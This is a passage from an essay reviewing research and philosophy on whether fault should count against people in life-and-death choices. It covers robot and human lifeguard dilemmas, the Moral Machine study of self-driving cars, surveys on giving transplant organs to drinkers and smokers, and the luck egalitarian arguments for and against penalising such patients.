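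The web survey found a weaker preference for saving more people. In its second story, a motor malfunction caused the crash, and visitors gave saving the two people an average rating of 5.10, compared with 4.93 for saving the fisherman. That 0.17-point gap is surprisingly small when one choice saves an extra life. All visitors read the story about the drunken motorboaters first, and some may still have felt sympathy for the fisherman when they rated the second. The rating scale also let people approve of both rescues, and more than a third of visitors gave each rescue the top rating.

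When Sundvall and colleagues combined their experiments, fault had about one and a half times as much effect as saving a second person. That figure mixes cases where fault and number conflict with cases like Study 5, where only number is at stake. Number counted for much more in Study 5, so a formula for weighing fault against lives could not simply use one and a half as a fixed ratio.

### Protecting the innocent or punishing the guilty

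People might want the lifeguard to save the fisherman because he is innocent, or because they want the motorboaters to suffer for what they did. Sundvall and colleagues did not ask about motives, but they think the case where everyone is drunk gives indirect evidence. If participants had wanted to punish, they could have preferred the rescue that left two guilty people in the water instead of one. Participants preferred to save the two, so the researchers tentatively conclude that protecting the innocent mattered more than punishing the guilty.

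This is good evidence against a wish to see drunk people drown, but weaker evidence against a belief in desert. Someone can believe that a wrongdoer deserves a lower place in the queue without believing that he deserves to die. That person would let the sober fisherman go first, but when everyone is drunk, no innocent person is waiting, so it makes sense to save as many as possible.

### Harsher judgements of robots

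People may expect more of a machine than of a human lifeguard, and the boat studies partly support this. Across the experiments, participants judged robots more harshly than humans for saving the guilty, but about the same for saving the innocent. The difference was clearest in Study 4a, when an android (a robot with a human-like appearance) saved one drunken fisherman and left two sober motorboaters to drown. Participants rated this 0.69 points less acceptable than the same choice by a human. When the android saved two drunken motorboaters instead of a sober fisherman, English speakers judged it no worse than a human, but Czech speakers rated it 0.40 points lower. So the difference between robot and human in the first experiment appeared again in only one of the two large experiments.

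A robot's appearance and intelligence may both matter. In Study 2a, participants judged an android that could think for itself more harshly for saving the motorboaters than they judged a simple drone or a human. In Study 2b, the drone could think for itself and the android could not, and participants judged both machines more harshly than the human.

Sundvall and colleagues offer several possible reasons. People may assume that a robot can decide calmly, while they sympathise with a human who faces an agonising choice. A human lifeguard may also risk drowning during the rescue. Participants did not want robots simply to save the most people. They applied broadly the same standards to both kinds of lifeguard, but judged robots more harshly for breaking them.

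The motorboaters had caused the accident, so these results may not apply to someone whose crime is unrelated to the emergency. The difference in the number of lives was also as small as possible. More people might put the number of lives first if the choice were between one innocent person and five guilty ones, but the researchers did not test this.

### Jaywalkers and criminals in the Moral Machine

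*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) used the Moral Machine, an online game about self-driving cars. In each dilemma, a car's brakes have suddenly failed, and it will kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves. Each group has up to five people, and players click on the outcome they prefer. A session consists of 13 dilemmas. The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, and researchers have since fitted models of moral judgement to the data.

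Traffic lights show whether pedestrians are breaking the law. Some dilemmas have no lights, and in others pedestrians cross on green or on red. When two groups are on separate parts of the crossing, one can have a green light while the other has a red. The program varies the lights at random, whatever else the dilemma is about.

The criminal is one of twenty characters. The designers placed the criminal and the homeless person in a category of "low social value", based on how they expected the public to see them, and set them against ordinary adults or people such as doctors and executives. Both sides in these dilemmas have the same number of people, so visitors can choose to save the other side over a criminal without causing more deaths. The label does not specify what the criminal did or whether he is still dangerous.

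Awad and colleagues measured the effect of number by setting a group against an identical group with one to four extra people. They then calculated how much more often visitors spared the larger group, averaging over all the other features. Only the preference for humans over pets had a larger effect than number. Age had a slightly smaller effect, with a gap of 0.49, which means that visitors spared the younger group about 75% of the time and the older group about 25%.

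Obeying the law ranked fourth of nine features, behind age, and Awad and colleagues describe the preference as moderate. In their plots of individual countries, the advantage for people crossing legally ranges from about 0.1 to 0.45, while the advantage for the larger group is mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. People in richer countries and in countries with stronger legal institutions tended to be harder on jaywalkers. The researchers suggest this is because people elsewhere see rules broken more often and punished less. If so, how much an act counts against someone may depend on how common it is where the person judging lives.

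When the criminal was alone on one side, visitors spared him less often than any other human character. Knight Science Journalism at MIT reported from a seminar by Awad that visitors were more likely to save dogs than criminals, and more likely to save criminals than cats. The result for the criminal measures how often visitors spared him compared with an ordinary adult, so its size can't be compared directly with the effects of the number of lives or of obeying the law. It does show that the label counted heavily against him, whether because visitors blamed him or because they feared him.

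People gave more weight to the number of lives than to lawbreaking in the Moral Machine, but more weight to fault than to number in the boat experiments. These results are compatible, because a jaywalker has done far less wrong than a drunk who crashes into somebody. The jaywalker didn't cause the car's brakes to fail, and he mainly put himself at risk by crossing on red. The motorboaters also outnumbered the fisherman by only one, whereas the average effect of number in the Moral Machine is about the same as the effect of two extra people.

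The game produced some dilemmas that resemble the boat dilemma, such as one man crossing on green against two people crossing on red. But the main results give the effect of number averaged over the traffic lights, and the effect of lawfulness averaged over the number of people, so they don't show how visitors decided when the two conflicted.

The visitors are not a representative sample of the world's population either. They chose to play, and most of those who answered questions about themselves were male, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties.

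### The objection to forced choices

The Moral Machine gives visitors no way to say that a car should ignore whether people are rich or poor. Bigman and Gray (2020) argue in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that it therefore makes people appear to want unequal treatment when they don't. They imagine a version that forces people to choose between Black and white pedestrians. The answers might reveal racial bias, but they wouldn't show that the public wants cars to discriminate by race.

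To test this, they asked 2,352 people in the US and UK how manufacturers should program self-driving cars. About half had to choose which group the car should save, and their answers closely matched those from the Moral Machine. The others could also choose to treat both groups equally. When people had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but when equal treatment was an option, 97.9% preferred it. Equal treatment was the most popular answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

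In their reply to Bigman and Gray, Awad and colleagues object to the wording of the options. The options that favoured one group referred to killing the other, but the equal option did not mention killing. Saying that the car should "indiscriminately kill" both groups would have been just as accurate and much less attractive.

Bigman and Gray had already tried a different wording on another 843 Americans. In this version, the equal option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, but remained high for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%). Lawfulness was the exception, as a narrow majority (53.1%) preferred to spare people who obey the law over people who break it, even though they could have chosen equal treatment.

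In a further survey, 89.9% of 993 Americans preferred a car that considers only features of the situation, such as the number of people, over one that also considers personal features such as age, gender and status. This is only weak evidence about fault, because people had to accept or reject the personal features all together. Someone who wanted the car to consider lawbreaking but not gender had no suitable option.

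Awad and colleagues also had unpublished answers from the Moral Machine itself. After their 13 decisions, visitors could use sliders to show how much each feature should matter, with equal treatment in the middle. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the most common position for gender, fitness and social status was equal treatment, even though the same people's decisions had favoured high-status characters. Most people set the sliders for obeying the law and saving more lives clearly to one side.

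Each slider started at an estimate based on the visitor's earlier choices, which may have influenced where the visitor left it. But the results were similar when the researchers counted only people who had moved the relevant slider.

The boat experiments avoid much of this problem because participants rated each decision and could give both rescues the same score. Many web visitors did so when a motor malfunction caused the crash. When the motorboaters were drunk, visitors rated saving them more than three points lower than saving the fisherman.

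## Blame for the past or prediction of the future

Suppose a transplant team has one liver and two patients who need it, and passes over the patient who drank heavily. The team may think he deserves lower priority because he ruined his own liver, or it may expect him to start drinking again and ruin the new one. Only the first reason departs from the utilitarian rule.

Blame for past drinking and prediction of relapse can lead to different choices, as an example with invented figures shows. The other patient would live ten more years with the liver. The drinker would live ten if he stays sober and four if he relapses, and his chance of relapsing is 30%. His expected gain is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2 years, so a utilitarian and a person who blames him would both choose the other patient. If the drinker were younger and would live fourteen years sober, his expected gain would be 0.7 × 14 + 0.3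 × 4 = 11 years, and a utilitarian would choose him. Anyone who still chose the other patient would be giving up a year of expected life, and the risk of relapse couldn't explain that choice because the 11 years already account for it.

We can't tell from ordinary opinion data whether people are blaming patients for the past or predicting the future. For example, in a Texas A&M University study reported by Neuroscience News, people ranked patients with alcohol use disorder as the least deserving of a transplant, and preferred patients whose illness was genetic or came from their work. Either reason could produce that ranking.

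Researchers have three ways to separate blame from prediction:

- They can hold prognosis equal, so that the expected medical result gives no reason to prefer either patient.
- They can give the patient at fault the better prognosis, so that blame and prediction favour different patients.
- They can ask people for their reasons.

All of these methods can mislead. Respondents told that a heavy drinker will do as well as anyone else may not believe it. Even if they do, a utilitarian could prefer the other patient to discourage drinking or to keep the public willing to donate organs. Setting blame against prognosis shows which matters more to respondents, but someone who blames the drinker a little will make the same choice as someone who doesn't blame him at all. People who explain their choices may give the reason that sounds most respectable.

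### Varying the cause and the prognosis separately

People don't follow a forecast as strictly as a utilitarian would, even when nobody is to blame. In *Public perceptions of the importance of prognosis in allocating transplantable livers to children*, Ubel and Loewenstein asked prospective jurors to distribute livers among groups of patients with different prognoses. As the gap in prognosis widened, fewer of them divided the livers equally. A utilitarian would favour the group with the better prognosis however narrow the gap was.

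Ubel, Jepson and colleagues (2001), in *Allocation of transplantable organs*, added fault to this kind of task. Prospective jurors divided 100 organs between two groups of 100 patients, and on average gave 33% of them to the group with a history of drinking or smoking and a poorer prognosis.

Blame can't fully explain why the jurors gave drinkers and smokers less than an equal share of the organs, because that group also had less to gain. The jurors were kinder to them than a utilitarian would have been, though some may also have blamed them. A utilitarian would have given them no organs, since the other group had enough patients to use all 100 and each organ would do more good there.

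Comparing the scenarios gives evidence of blame. In some, drinking or smoking had caused the organ failure, while in others it had only worsened the patients' prospects after a transplant. The prognosis was poorer in both, so prognosis gives no obvious reason to treat them differently. The jurors still gave fewer organs to patients whose behaviour had caused the failure, and a difference that large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times.

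Whether the patients drank or smoked made no clear difference, but the jurors' own smoking did. Jurors who had never smoked penalised the patients most, and current smokers penalised them least. This fits blame, because people tend to judge faults they share less harshly. It could also fit prediction, if smokers are more hopeful about how other smokers will do.

An earlier experiment, reported in *Social Acceptability, Personal Responsibility, and Prognosis in Public Judgments and Transplant Allocation*, gave a different result about causes. Ubel, Baron and Asch (1999) asked 283 prospective jurors in Philadelphia to distribute hearts between patients with and without a history of smoking, injecting drugs, or eating a fatty diet against a doctor's advice. Each juror received one of five versions of the questionnaire, which differed in the patients' prognosis and in whether the behaviour had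 caused the organ failure.

Prognosis affected how the jurors distributed the hearts, but whether patients had caused their own illness did not. The jurors were also less willing to give hearts to people who injected drugs than to smokers or people with fatty diets, even when the drug users had better outcomes. The researchers concluded that many people simply regard patients with such histories as less worthy of an organ.

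"Less worthy" could mean less deserving, if the jurors thought that drug users had forfeited some of their claim by breaking the law. It could also reflect dislike of drug users as a group, regardless of what any of them had done. Controlling for prognosis rules out only medical predictions, so some jurors may even have been predicting something else, for instance that drug users would commit crimes.

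The two experiments produced different results on whether causing one's own illness matters, perhaps partly because of their designs. The earlier questionnaire had five versions split among 283 jurors, so only about 57 people read each one, and a modest effect could have gone undetected. The later experiment used four scenarios, and if each juror read all of them, jurors would easily have seen the difference between causing an illness and merely worsening a prognosis.

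### When the patient at fault would benefit more

The lifestyle-contract survey directly compared blame with prognosis. The researchers analysed answers from 81 UK adults, after excluding 20 who failed attention checks. More than two-thirds were women and more than half were under 35, so the percentages are only a rough guide to British opinion.

In the blood-clot case, two patients need an expensive treatment for damage from clots in the lungs. One is a smoker who is willing to take blood-thinning medicine. The other refuses the medicine and has a genetic disorder that causes clots. Respondents could choose either patient or toss a coin, and the table shows how they answered this case and three others.

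| Treatment | Patient A | Patient B | Chose A | Chose B | Neither preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| for lung clots | smoker, will take blood thinners | genetic disorder, refuses blood thinners | 50.6% | 17.3% | 32.1% |
| for hepatitis | infected by sharing needles, accepts monitoring of medication | infected by a blood transfusion, refuses monitoring | 27.2% | 34.6% | 38.3% |
| liver transplant | tried to stop drinking and failed | never tried to stop | 51.9% | 1.2% | 46.9% |
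| for cancer | stopped smoking | tried to stop smoking and failed | 70.4% | 1.2% | 28.4% |

In the blood-clot case, about three times as many people chose the smoker as chose the blameless patient. The researchers read this as a sign that people care more about getting the most from a scarce treatment than about punishing patients for causing their illness.

The result is weaker evidence for that than it looks, because the patient with the genetic disorder is also partly at fault. He did nothing to cause his clots, but he is refusing a medicine that would make an expensive treatment work better. Someone could pass him over because he will benefit less, or because they think a person who won't do his part has a weaker claim to treatment. The case therefore compares past fault with a mixture of prognosis and present fault.

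The hepatitis case was meant to test the same principle, but more people chose the blameless patient than the patient at fault. *Prospective Intention-Based Lifestyle Contracts* offers two explanations. The health system causes the harm when a transfusion is contaminated, so people may have thought it owed the victim a cure. Injecting drugs also carries a heavy stigma, which is consistent with what Ubel, Baron and Asch found about hearts.

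Another, simpler difference between the cases is that the man with clots refuses the medicine itself, whereas the transfusion patient only refuses to let anyone monitor whether he takes his, and might take every pill. If respondents thought he might, they had less reason to pass him over because of his prognosis, and some of the swing towards him had nothing to do with blame or stigma.

The liver case in the table comes closer to holding prognosis equal, since neither patient has stopped drinking. Just over half of respondents still preferred the one who had tried to stop. They may have been crediting him for the effort, which is a backward-looking reason, although a person who has tried once may also be more likely to succeed next time. In the cancer case both patients had tried, and 70% preferred the one who had succeeded. Success improves the prognosis, but the researchers point out that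 people may also take it as a sign of stronger will or a more serious attempt, and reward that.

### Past fault and broken promises

The same respondents rated general statements about responsibility. Most (72.8%) disagreed that a person should be held responsible for past choices "just because that is what they deserve". A smaller majority (54.3%) disagreed with holding people responsible because it produces better outcomes for society.

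More than a quarter of people may believe in desert. The words "just because" make desert the only reason, so someone who thinks it is one reason among several could reasonably disagree. The preceding question was about healthcare, and the researchers suspect that respondents still had patients in mind. The same people might have been willing to say that a thief deserves punishment.

Respondents were more willing to penalise a patient for breaking an agreement than for causing his own illness. Under a lifestyle contract, a patient agrees to specified healthy behaviour and gets lower priority for later treatment if he doesn't keep to it. Among respondents, 65.4% supported lower priority after several broken contracts and 46.9% after one. Only 40.8% agreed that priority should depend on responsibility for the disease.

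The researchers call the contract "prospective" because it sets a duty for the future instead of judging how the patient became ill. But by the time a hospital lowers his priority for breaking the contract, the breach is in the past, and people may blame him for it because he had fair warning and gave his word. Or they may take three broken contracts as good evidence that he will waste a fourth chance. The ratings show that people are more willing to penalise a patient for a broken agreement than for an old habit, but not whether the reason is blame or prediction.

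The researchers' proposal based on these results also combines blame with prediction. A patient who sincerely tries to change and fails would keep his priority. A rule based only on prognosis would depend on whether he is still drinking, so letting him keep it makes sense mainly as a judgement about fault.

### Blaming someone in advance

Predicting what a patient will do can also involve blaming them for it. *Should predicted smokers get transplants* (2018), a blog post from the Uehiro Centre, an Oxford ethics centre, describes a hypothetical patient, Jack, whose future smoking might cause his transplant to fail. A transplant team could treat this risk as a poor prognosis. But it could also reason that Jack would be morally responsible for the failure, and that anyone who considers past responsibility has no clear reason to ignore future responsibility.

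This reasoning conflicts with the principle that people can deserve something only for what they have already done. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* adds that a patient who dies without a liver transplant never has a chance to control the predicted behaviour that counted against him. One reply is that he may already be responsible for the prediction if he knowingly did things that made the behaviour more likely. Holding people accountable in advance is still hard to justify, according to the paper, which bases its case for using such predictions on the lives they would save.

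The paper's survey of 172 UK adults helps to answer a separate question, whether ordinary people blame in advance. The researchers randomly split the respondents into two groups. Both groups read that an AI system had predicted that Patient X was twice as likely as Patient Y to reject a new liver and lose it within six months. They also read that such predictions are right 90% of the time. One group read that X's risk was higher because his immune system was primed to attack the liver, and the other read that it was higher because he was less likely to take his anti-rejection medicine.

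The expected medical result is the same in both versions, so a person who cared only about prognosis would give the same answer to both. A person who blamed X in advance for neglecting his medicine should have been harsher in the version about medicine, but respondents were more lenient in that version. When the problem was X's expected behaviour, 69.8% agreed that Y should come first, compared with 91.9% when it was his immune system. Average agreement on a scale from 1 to 7 was 4.87 for the behaviour version and 5.36 for the immune system version.

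So there is no sign that blame in advance increased the penalty overall. Roughly one person in five seems to have been willing to act on a biological forecast but not on a behavioural one, perhaps because it felt unfair to condemn X for something he hadn't done. They may also have doubted that anyone can predict behaviour with 90% accuracy. The wording probably encouraged that doubt, because both versions said that the prediction came from a genetic test, which seems an unlikely way to predict whether someone will take his pills. Mentioning the test may also have made his failure to take them seem outside his control.

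The survey also listed thirteen factors and asked whether each should affect priority for a liver. Most respondents wanted to favour patients with a higher chance of survival (92.9%), those more likely to take their medicine (78.6%) and those whom doctors expected to drink less (76.5%). A majority also favoured patients who had drunk less in the past, which could reflect either blame or a prediction about the future.

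The pattern was different for crime. Only 24.7% wanted to favour patients with a lower predicted risk of committing crimes, and most thought that past crime was irrelevant too. If fear of future offences were the main reason for holding a criminal record against patients, more people should have wanted to use the prediction. The result seems inconsistent with the ventilator ratings, where most people thought a violent crime was relevant, but this may be because "past crime" includes shoplifting as well as assault.

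### The reasons people give

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public about who should receive a kidney. They asked participants to imagine sitting on a hospital committee writing new rules, and to explain their judgements as they made them.

The interviews show that people can use the same fact about a patient to predict the future or to assign blame. One participant thought that smoking, alcohol and drug use "may come into play" and wanted to look for patients who had such problems under some control. This participant was judging whether a new kidney would be safe. Another said that past behaviour should "absolutely matter" if the patient had been warned about the consequences. The warning makes the patient more responsible for what happened but does little to change the prediction.

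Participants treated obesity in the same two ways. Most of those who thought it relevant were concerned about surgery and recovery, while two connected it with responsibility. Others wanted to be careful about considering obesity because poverty, genes or another illness can cause it.

The researchers grouped what they heard into six values and judged which of these fit an expected-utility model. Such a model multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, as in the liver calculation above. The counts below include the participants whom Keswani and colleagues cite for each value. With 20 interviews, the counts show only that none of the values was rare.

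| Value | Participants cited | Fits expected utility? |
|---|---|---|
| Favour patients who gain most from the kidney | 10 | yes |
| Favour patients whose need is most urgent | 8 | yes |
| Favour patients whose survival benefits more people | 7 | yes |
| Favour patients likely to act responsibly in future | 7 | yes |
| Lower the priority of patients who acted irresponsibly in the past | 9 | not easily |
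| Avoid unfair treatment, such as penalising what patients can't control | 8 | not easily |

Past irresponsibility fits poorly into a utility function because it changes neither the outcomes of a transplant nor their probabilities. Fairness fits poorly because some participants treated it as a limit on which features anyone may use, and others as a reason to give a feature less weight or to use it only to break ties. Keswani and colleagues note that some scholars think a utility function can include such considerations, while others have stressed how difficult that is.

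Of the 20 participants, seven used past conduct to judge future responsibility, nine held it against the patient in its own right, and three did both. People therefore can't be sorted simply into those who blame and those who predict. Participants who blamed patients for the past also didn't always consider the same conduct. The participant who insisted that warnings matter also thought, as others did, that it was unfair to use social factors from a patient's past, such as a criminal record.

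Group discussions in Germany suggest that some people turn to prediction because blame makes them uncomfortable. For *Public preferences for the allocation of donor organs for transplantation*, Oedingen, Bartling and colleagues (2020) brought together 31 people in Hannover for six group discussions of about two hours each. No group could agree on how to allocate organs. Participants were most morally uncomfortable about whether to consider a patient's own fault.

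Some participants spoke openly about fault. One contrasted people who are ill from birth with those who need an organ "due to negligence". Another said that hospitals shouldn't exclude alcoholics, smokers and drug users as such, but thought it perfectly justifiable to pass over them because of their worse prognosis. Opponents pointed out that second-hand smoke also causes lung cancer, and that people facing death may change their habits.

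Oedingen and colleagues think some participants used lifestyle to predict whether a transplant would succeed, to avoid the dilemma about fault. They point out that patients with and without unhealthy habits now have very similar survival times. If so, these participants' predictions were largely wrong.

Participants who made a wrong forecast may have been honestly mistaken rather than hiding another motive. Most had no experience of transplants, and it is natural to suppose that a smoker will do badly with new lungs. Researchers could test this by giving people the true survival figures and asking again. People who had made an honest mistake would probably drop the penalty, while those who had wanted a presentable reason for it would probably give a different one.

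### Abstinence rules

Oedingen and colleagues report that, as of 2020, most allocation policies required at least six months without alcohol before a liver transplant and six months without smoking before a lung transplant. The medical reasons they give are that the damaged organ may recover during the wait and that the patient becomes less likely to relapse.

Both reasons concern the future, and the hope of recovery isn't a reason to penalise anyone, since a patient whose liver recovers no longer needs a transplant. But a person who blames drinkers could support the same rule, seeing six months of sobriety as a way to earn the organ or as a delay that the patient brought on himself. We therefore can't infer a person's reason from their support for the rule.

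The two reasons for the six-month rule lead to different decisions about some patients. Suppose a patient stopped drinking two months ago, has a stable home and a strong reason to stay sober, and will die before the six months are up. If the rule is meant to prevent relapse, the team should ask how likely he is to relapse and make an exception if the risk is low. But a low risk is no reason to shorten the wait if the rule is meant to make him earn the liver.

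Official guidance, as *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* describes it, concerns patients' future behaviour. Under UK guidelines, teams should select patients who are likely to attend follow-up and unlikely to return to a damaging pattern of drinking. Australian guidelines exclude patients at high risk of behaviour that could endanger the new organ. Neither passage makes selection depend on whether the patient was to blame for needing a liver.

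Relapse is a legitimate medical concern. The paper describes a return to drinking as the strongest available predictor of death after a transplant. This is compatible with the similar survival rates that Oedingen and colleagues report, because most recipients may stay sober, and transplant teams presumably chose them partly because they seemed unlikely to relapse. A history of drinking would then be a poor guide to survival among recipients, even though drinking after the operation is very dangerous.

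Predicting who will relapse is harder. A preliminary AI model for predicting harmful drinking after a liver transplant scored 0.69 on a common measure of accuracy. This means that when comparing a patient who went on to drink harmfully with one who didn't, the model gave the first patient the higher risk about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Of the patients it flagged, 82% did drink harmfully, so using the model to set transplant priority would have lowered the priority of the other 18% for harmful drinking that never happened.

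The score that many countries use to predict who will die while waiting for a liver is only about as accurate as the relapse model (0.7). A person who accepts that score but rejects the relapse model must object to something other than its accuracy, such as the unfairness of judging people on what they might do.

Doctors sometimes still count alcoholism against a patient who has met a sobriety requirement. Half of the Norwegian doctors passed over the alcoholic even though he had been sober for a year, twice the usual period. If they accepted six months as enough to make a patient eligible, doubts about what a year of sobriety proves can't fully explain their choice.

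### How much of the penalty survives

When a patient has committed a crime, controlling for prognosis does little to show whether people are blaming him, because they may instead be reacting to the danger he poses to others. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to describe an offender who can no longer hurt anyone and see whether people still put another patient ahead of him.

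Some of the penalty for drinking, smoking and drug use remains after allowing for prognosis, but the experiments don't give a single percentage for it. Ubel and colleagues' jurors gave drinkers and smokers 17 percentage points less than an equal share. The part due to blame is probably smaller, since these patients also had a worse prognosis. Drug users fared worst, remaining below smokers even with better outcomes.

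The lifestyle-contract survey gives the clearest estimate of how many people would put fault ahead of benefit. About one respondent in six chose a blameless patient over a smoker who would benefit more. About one in three chose the blameless patient when the other had shared needles, though some of that is due to sympathy for the blameless patient, who had received a bad transfusion.

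## Whether past conduct should count

Some people who pass over a drinker or an offender are blaming him, and they may be right to. One argument for this, from fairness, is that when doctors can't treat both patients, someone who chose to run a known risk has a weaker claim than someone who didn't. Another, from desert, is that people who do serious wrong deserve less, whether or not the wrong made them ill. The two are easy to confuse because both count against a patient who is "at fault", but only the argument from desert counts against the man in the kidney case who once committed an assault.

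### The argument from fairness

The fairness argument draws on luck egalitarianism, a theory about which inequalities are unjust. The theory usually starts from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's 1981 distinction between option luck and brute luck. Option luck is the outcome of a gamble that someone took willingly, knowing what might happen, while brute luck is the outcome of a risk they did not choose. As Arneson (1999) describes the theory, the aim of justice is to remove the effects of bad luck that people suffer through no fault or choice of their own, but inequalities that arise from voluntary choice or faulty conduct may stand. *Better in theory than in practise?* (Björk, Helgesson and Juth, 2020) gives a stricter definition, under which it is unjust to neutralise inequalities that result from imprudent choices.

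*Should Alcoholics Be Deprioritized for Liver Transplantation?* (Allhoff, 2005) illustrates the idea with two homeowners. One sets fire to his own house, and the other loses hers to a tornado. If there is only enough relief money for one of them, most people would give it to the tornado victim.

For a liver, the argument has four premises:

- Two patients need a liver, and there is only one.
- One of them chose to drink heavily, knew the risk and could have done otherwise, while the other took no such risk.
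- The drinking caused the first patient's liver failure.
- When somebody has to bear a loss, it is fairer for it to fall on a person who chose to risk it than on a person who didn't.

If all four are true, the second patient should get the liver. The argument doesn't depend on drinking being wicked, so it would apply equally to a man who poisoned his liver by eating wild mushrooms he knew he couldn't identify.

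Luck egalitarianism gives no reason to penalise a patient for an unrelated crime. The man who committed the assault did not risk his kidneys by doing so, and his kidney failure is as much a matter of brute luck as the other patient's. Luck egalitarians would let him bear the costs of his assault, such as a prison sentence or a lost job, but kidney failure isn't one of them. The result would be different for a robber whom a guard shot during the robbery, or for the driver who ran the red light, because their own conduct caused their injuries.

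*Should Alcoholics Compete Equally for Liver Transplantation?* (Moss and Siegler, 1991) makes the best-known case for applying this kind of reasoning in hospitals. At the time, US health officials were proposing that Medicare should cover liver transplants for alcoholics who had stopped drinking. Moss and Siegler thought these patients should still be eligible, but lower on the waiting list than people whose livers had failed through no fault of their own. They argued that a child born with a fatal liver disease should have the chance of a first normal liver before an adult who was born with a normal liver gets a second.

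Moss and Siegler's argument relies heavily on scarcity. About 64,000 Americans died of liver disease in 1985, at least 36,000 of them because of alcohol, and surgeons performed fewer than 2,000 liver transplants in 1989. A patient with kidney failure could survive on dialysis, but there was no substitute for a liver. They thought hospitals should otherwise treat patients according to need, whatever the cause, and said drinkers should get their fair share of intensive-care beds. They considered ventilators only "relatively scarce", which was reasonable in 1991. Their argument could apply to ventilators too in a pandemic that leaves some patients without one.

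### Whether the patient had a choice

Allhoff doubts that an alcoholic is much like a man who burns down his own house. An alcoholic may have chosen to start drinking and then become unable to stop, or genes and surroundings may have compelled even the first drink. Even among those who chose to start, hardly anyone knowingly risked their liver.

There is good evidence that people's control over their drinking varies. Mega, Franchi and colleagues (2026) report in *Alcohol-related liver disease and access to liver transplantation* that 75–80% of patients with alcohol-related liver disease have a moderate or severe alcohol use disorder, and that twin and adoption studies put its heritability at about 50%. Heritability alone doesn't show that anyone was compelled to drink. The philosopher Walter Glannon, a prominent defender of holding drinkers responsible, argues that genes make addiction more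 likely but don't determine what a person does. The ethicist Robert Veatch adds that treating nobody's drinking as even partly free would make all ethics impossible. Hu and Primc (2023) describe both arguments in *Should responsibility be used as a tiebreaker* and note that hardly anyone still claims that alcoholics are fully responsible, so the debate is now about partial responsibility.

Moss and Siegler try to avoid the problem by blaming patients for a different choice, their failure to get treatment in the years before they developed serious liver disease. They accept that alcoholism is a disease and that alcoholics aren't responsible for having it. But they argue that an alcoholic has to seek treatment and stick to it, just as a person with diabetes has to keep taking insulin. Serious liver disease usually takes ten to twenty years of heavy drinking to develop, and Moss and Siegler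 cite a review in which more than two-thirds of patients who accepted treatment improved.

That is fair only if the patient had a real opportunity. Mega and colleagues cite a UK study of 799 people who died of alcohol-related liver disease. More than half were not diagnosed with it until the last six months of their lives, if at all, although the typical patient had been in hospital five times in the previous five years. Hu and Primc add that many alcoholics have other mental disorders that weaken their control, and that stigma discourages them from asking for help.

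Moss and Siegler make some allowance for this. They would consider a patient who is now abstinent and had not been offered treatment before, and they think poor patients have a stronger claim than rich ones because many treatment programmes are closed to them. These exceptions are sensible, but they undermine a general rule against patients with alcohol-related disease, because a hospital would have to find out which patients had refused help and which had never been offered it.

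*There is no such thing as getting sick justly or unjustly* reports interviews with 15 Norwegian clinicians in obesity treatment, infectious disease and transplantation, who regularly met patients whom others might blame. Several doubted that these patients could have avoided their behaviour. One thought that addiction may reflect a very bad childhood in which "the system has failed in the first place". Another said that morbid obesity involves hormones and complex processes in the brain, and isn't a matter of someone pulling themselves together.

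Knowledge is a further condition. Brudney (2007), in *Are Alcoholics Less Deserving of Liver Transplants?*, argues that drinkers have a lesser claim only when their conduct amounts to callous indifference to other people's needs, which requires knowing about the shortage of livers as well as the dangers of alcohol. Brudney concedes that few drinkers know enough, but thinks people who have already had a transplant are an exception, since hospitals can make sure they understand.

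In practice, it can be unclear whether a patient has been warned. In the American Society of Transplantation's *Additional Q&A from January 15, 2026 PSECOP Ethics Webinar* (2026), a questioner describes patients with a fatty liver and abnormal blood tests whose doctors advised them to drink less and lose weight. The questioner's centre was struggling to decide whether that advice counted as a diagnosis of alcohol-related liver disease. This matters because some proposed criteria would rule out an early transplant for anyone who kept drinking after such a diagnosis.

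### Unlucky drinkers and other patients at fault

Only an estimated 10–20% of heavy drinkers develop cirrhosis, severe scarring of the liver, and Mega and colleagues name several genes that raise or lower the risk. Two friends can therefore drink the same amount for twenty years and end up with one needing a transplant and the other well. Philosophers call it moral luck when factors outside people's control affect how much blame or penalty they receive. It seems unfair to penalise one friend for drinking when the other drank just as much and faces no penalty.

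A luck egalitarian can reply that the sick friend is competing for a liver with a patient who never took the gamble, not with his healthy friend, who doesn't need one. They can also say that people who gamble accept that they may lose. This reply defends the fairness argument well, but it wouldn't help someone who thinks the sick friend deserves less for behaving badly, since the healthy friend behaved just as badly.

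Society could also make everyone who takes the risk pay in advance, for example through a tax on alcohol, instead of penalising those who fall ill. Björk and colleagues conclude that both approaches are flawed by luck egalitarianism's own standards. A tax would be of limited help with transplants anyway, because it could fund operations but wouldn't provide the livers they require.

The philosophers Carl Cohen and Martin Benjamin, writing with a transplant ethics committee, replied to Moss and Siegler in the same issue of the journal. They argued that if fault lowers an alcoholic's priority, it should also lower the priority of every other patient who is equally at fault for needing treatment. Hospitals would then have to investigate how all their patients had lived, which they do not do and could not do fairly.

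Hu and Primc show how far this problem extends among liver patients. Fatty liver disease can be linked to obesity, and liver cancer to smoking or drug use. Moss and Siegler answer the charge of discrimination by arguing that livers are uniquely scarce, and that doctors can rarely trace heart disease to one particular habit. Scarcity may explain why a hospital would consider fault for livers and not for hospital beds, but it doesn't explain why drinking should count and overeating should not when two people need the same liver.

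### How much a careless patient should lose

A person could accept that the drinker chose the risk and still deny that he should bear the whole loss. Anderson (1999), in *What Is the Point of Equality?*, objects that luck egalitarians abandon people who suffer through their own imprudence. Suppose the driver who ran the red light is the only person hurt and a surgeon is available. His injuries are bad option luck, so a strict luck egalitarian would see no injustice in leaving him untreated. Anderson instead proposes "democratic equality", which aims for people to live together as equals. Everyone, including careless drivers, would have a claim to the healthcare they need to live this way.

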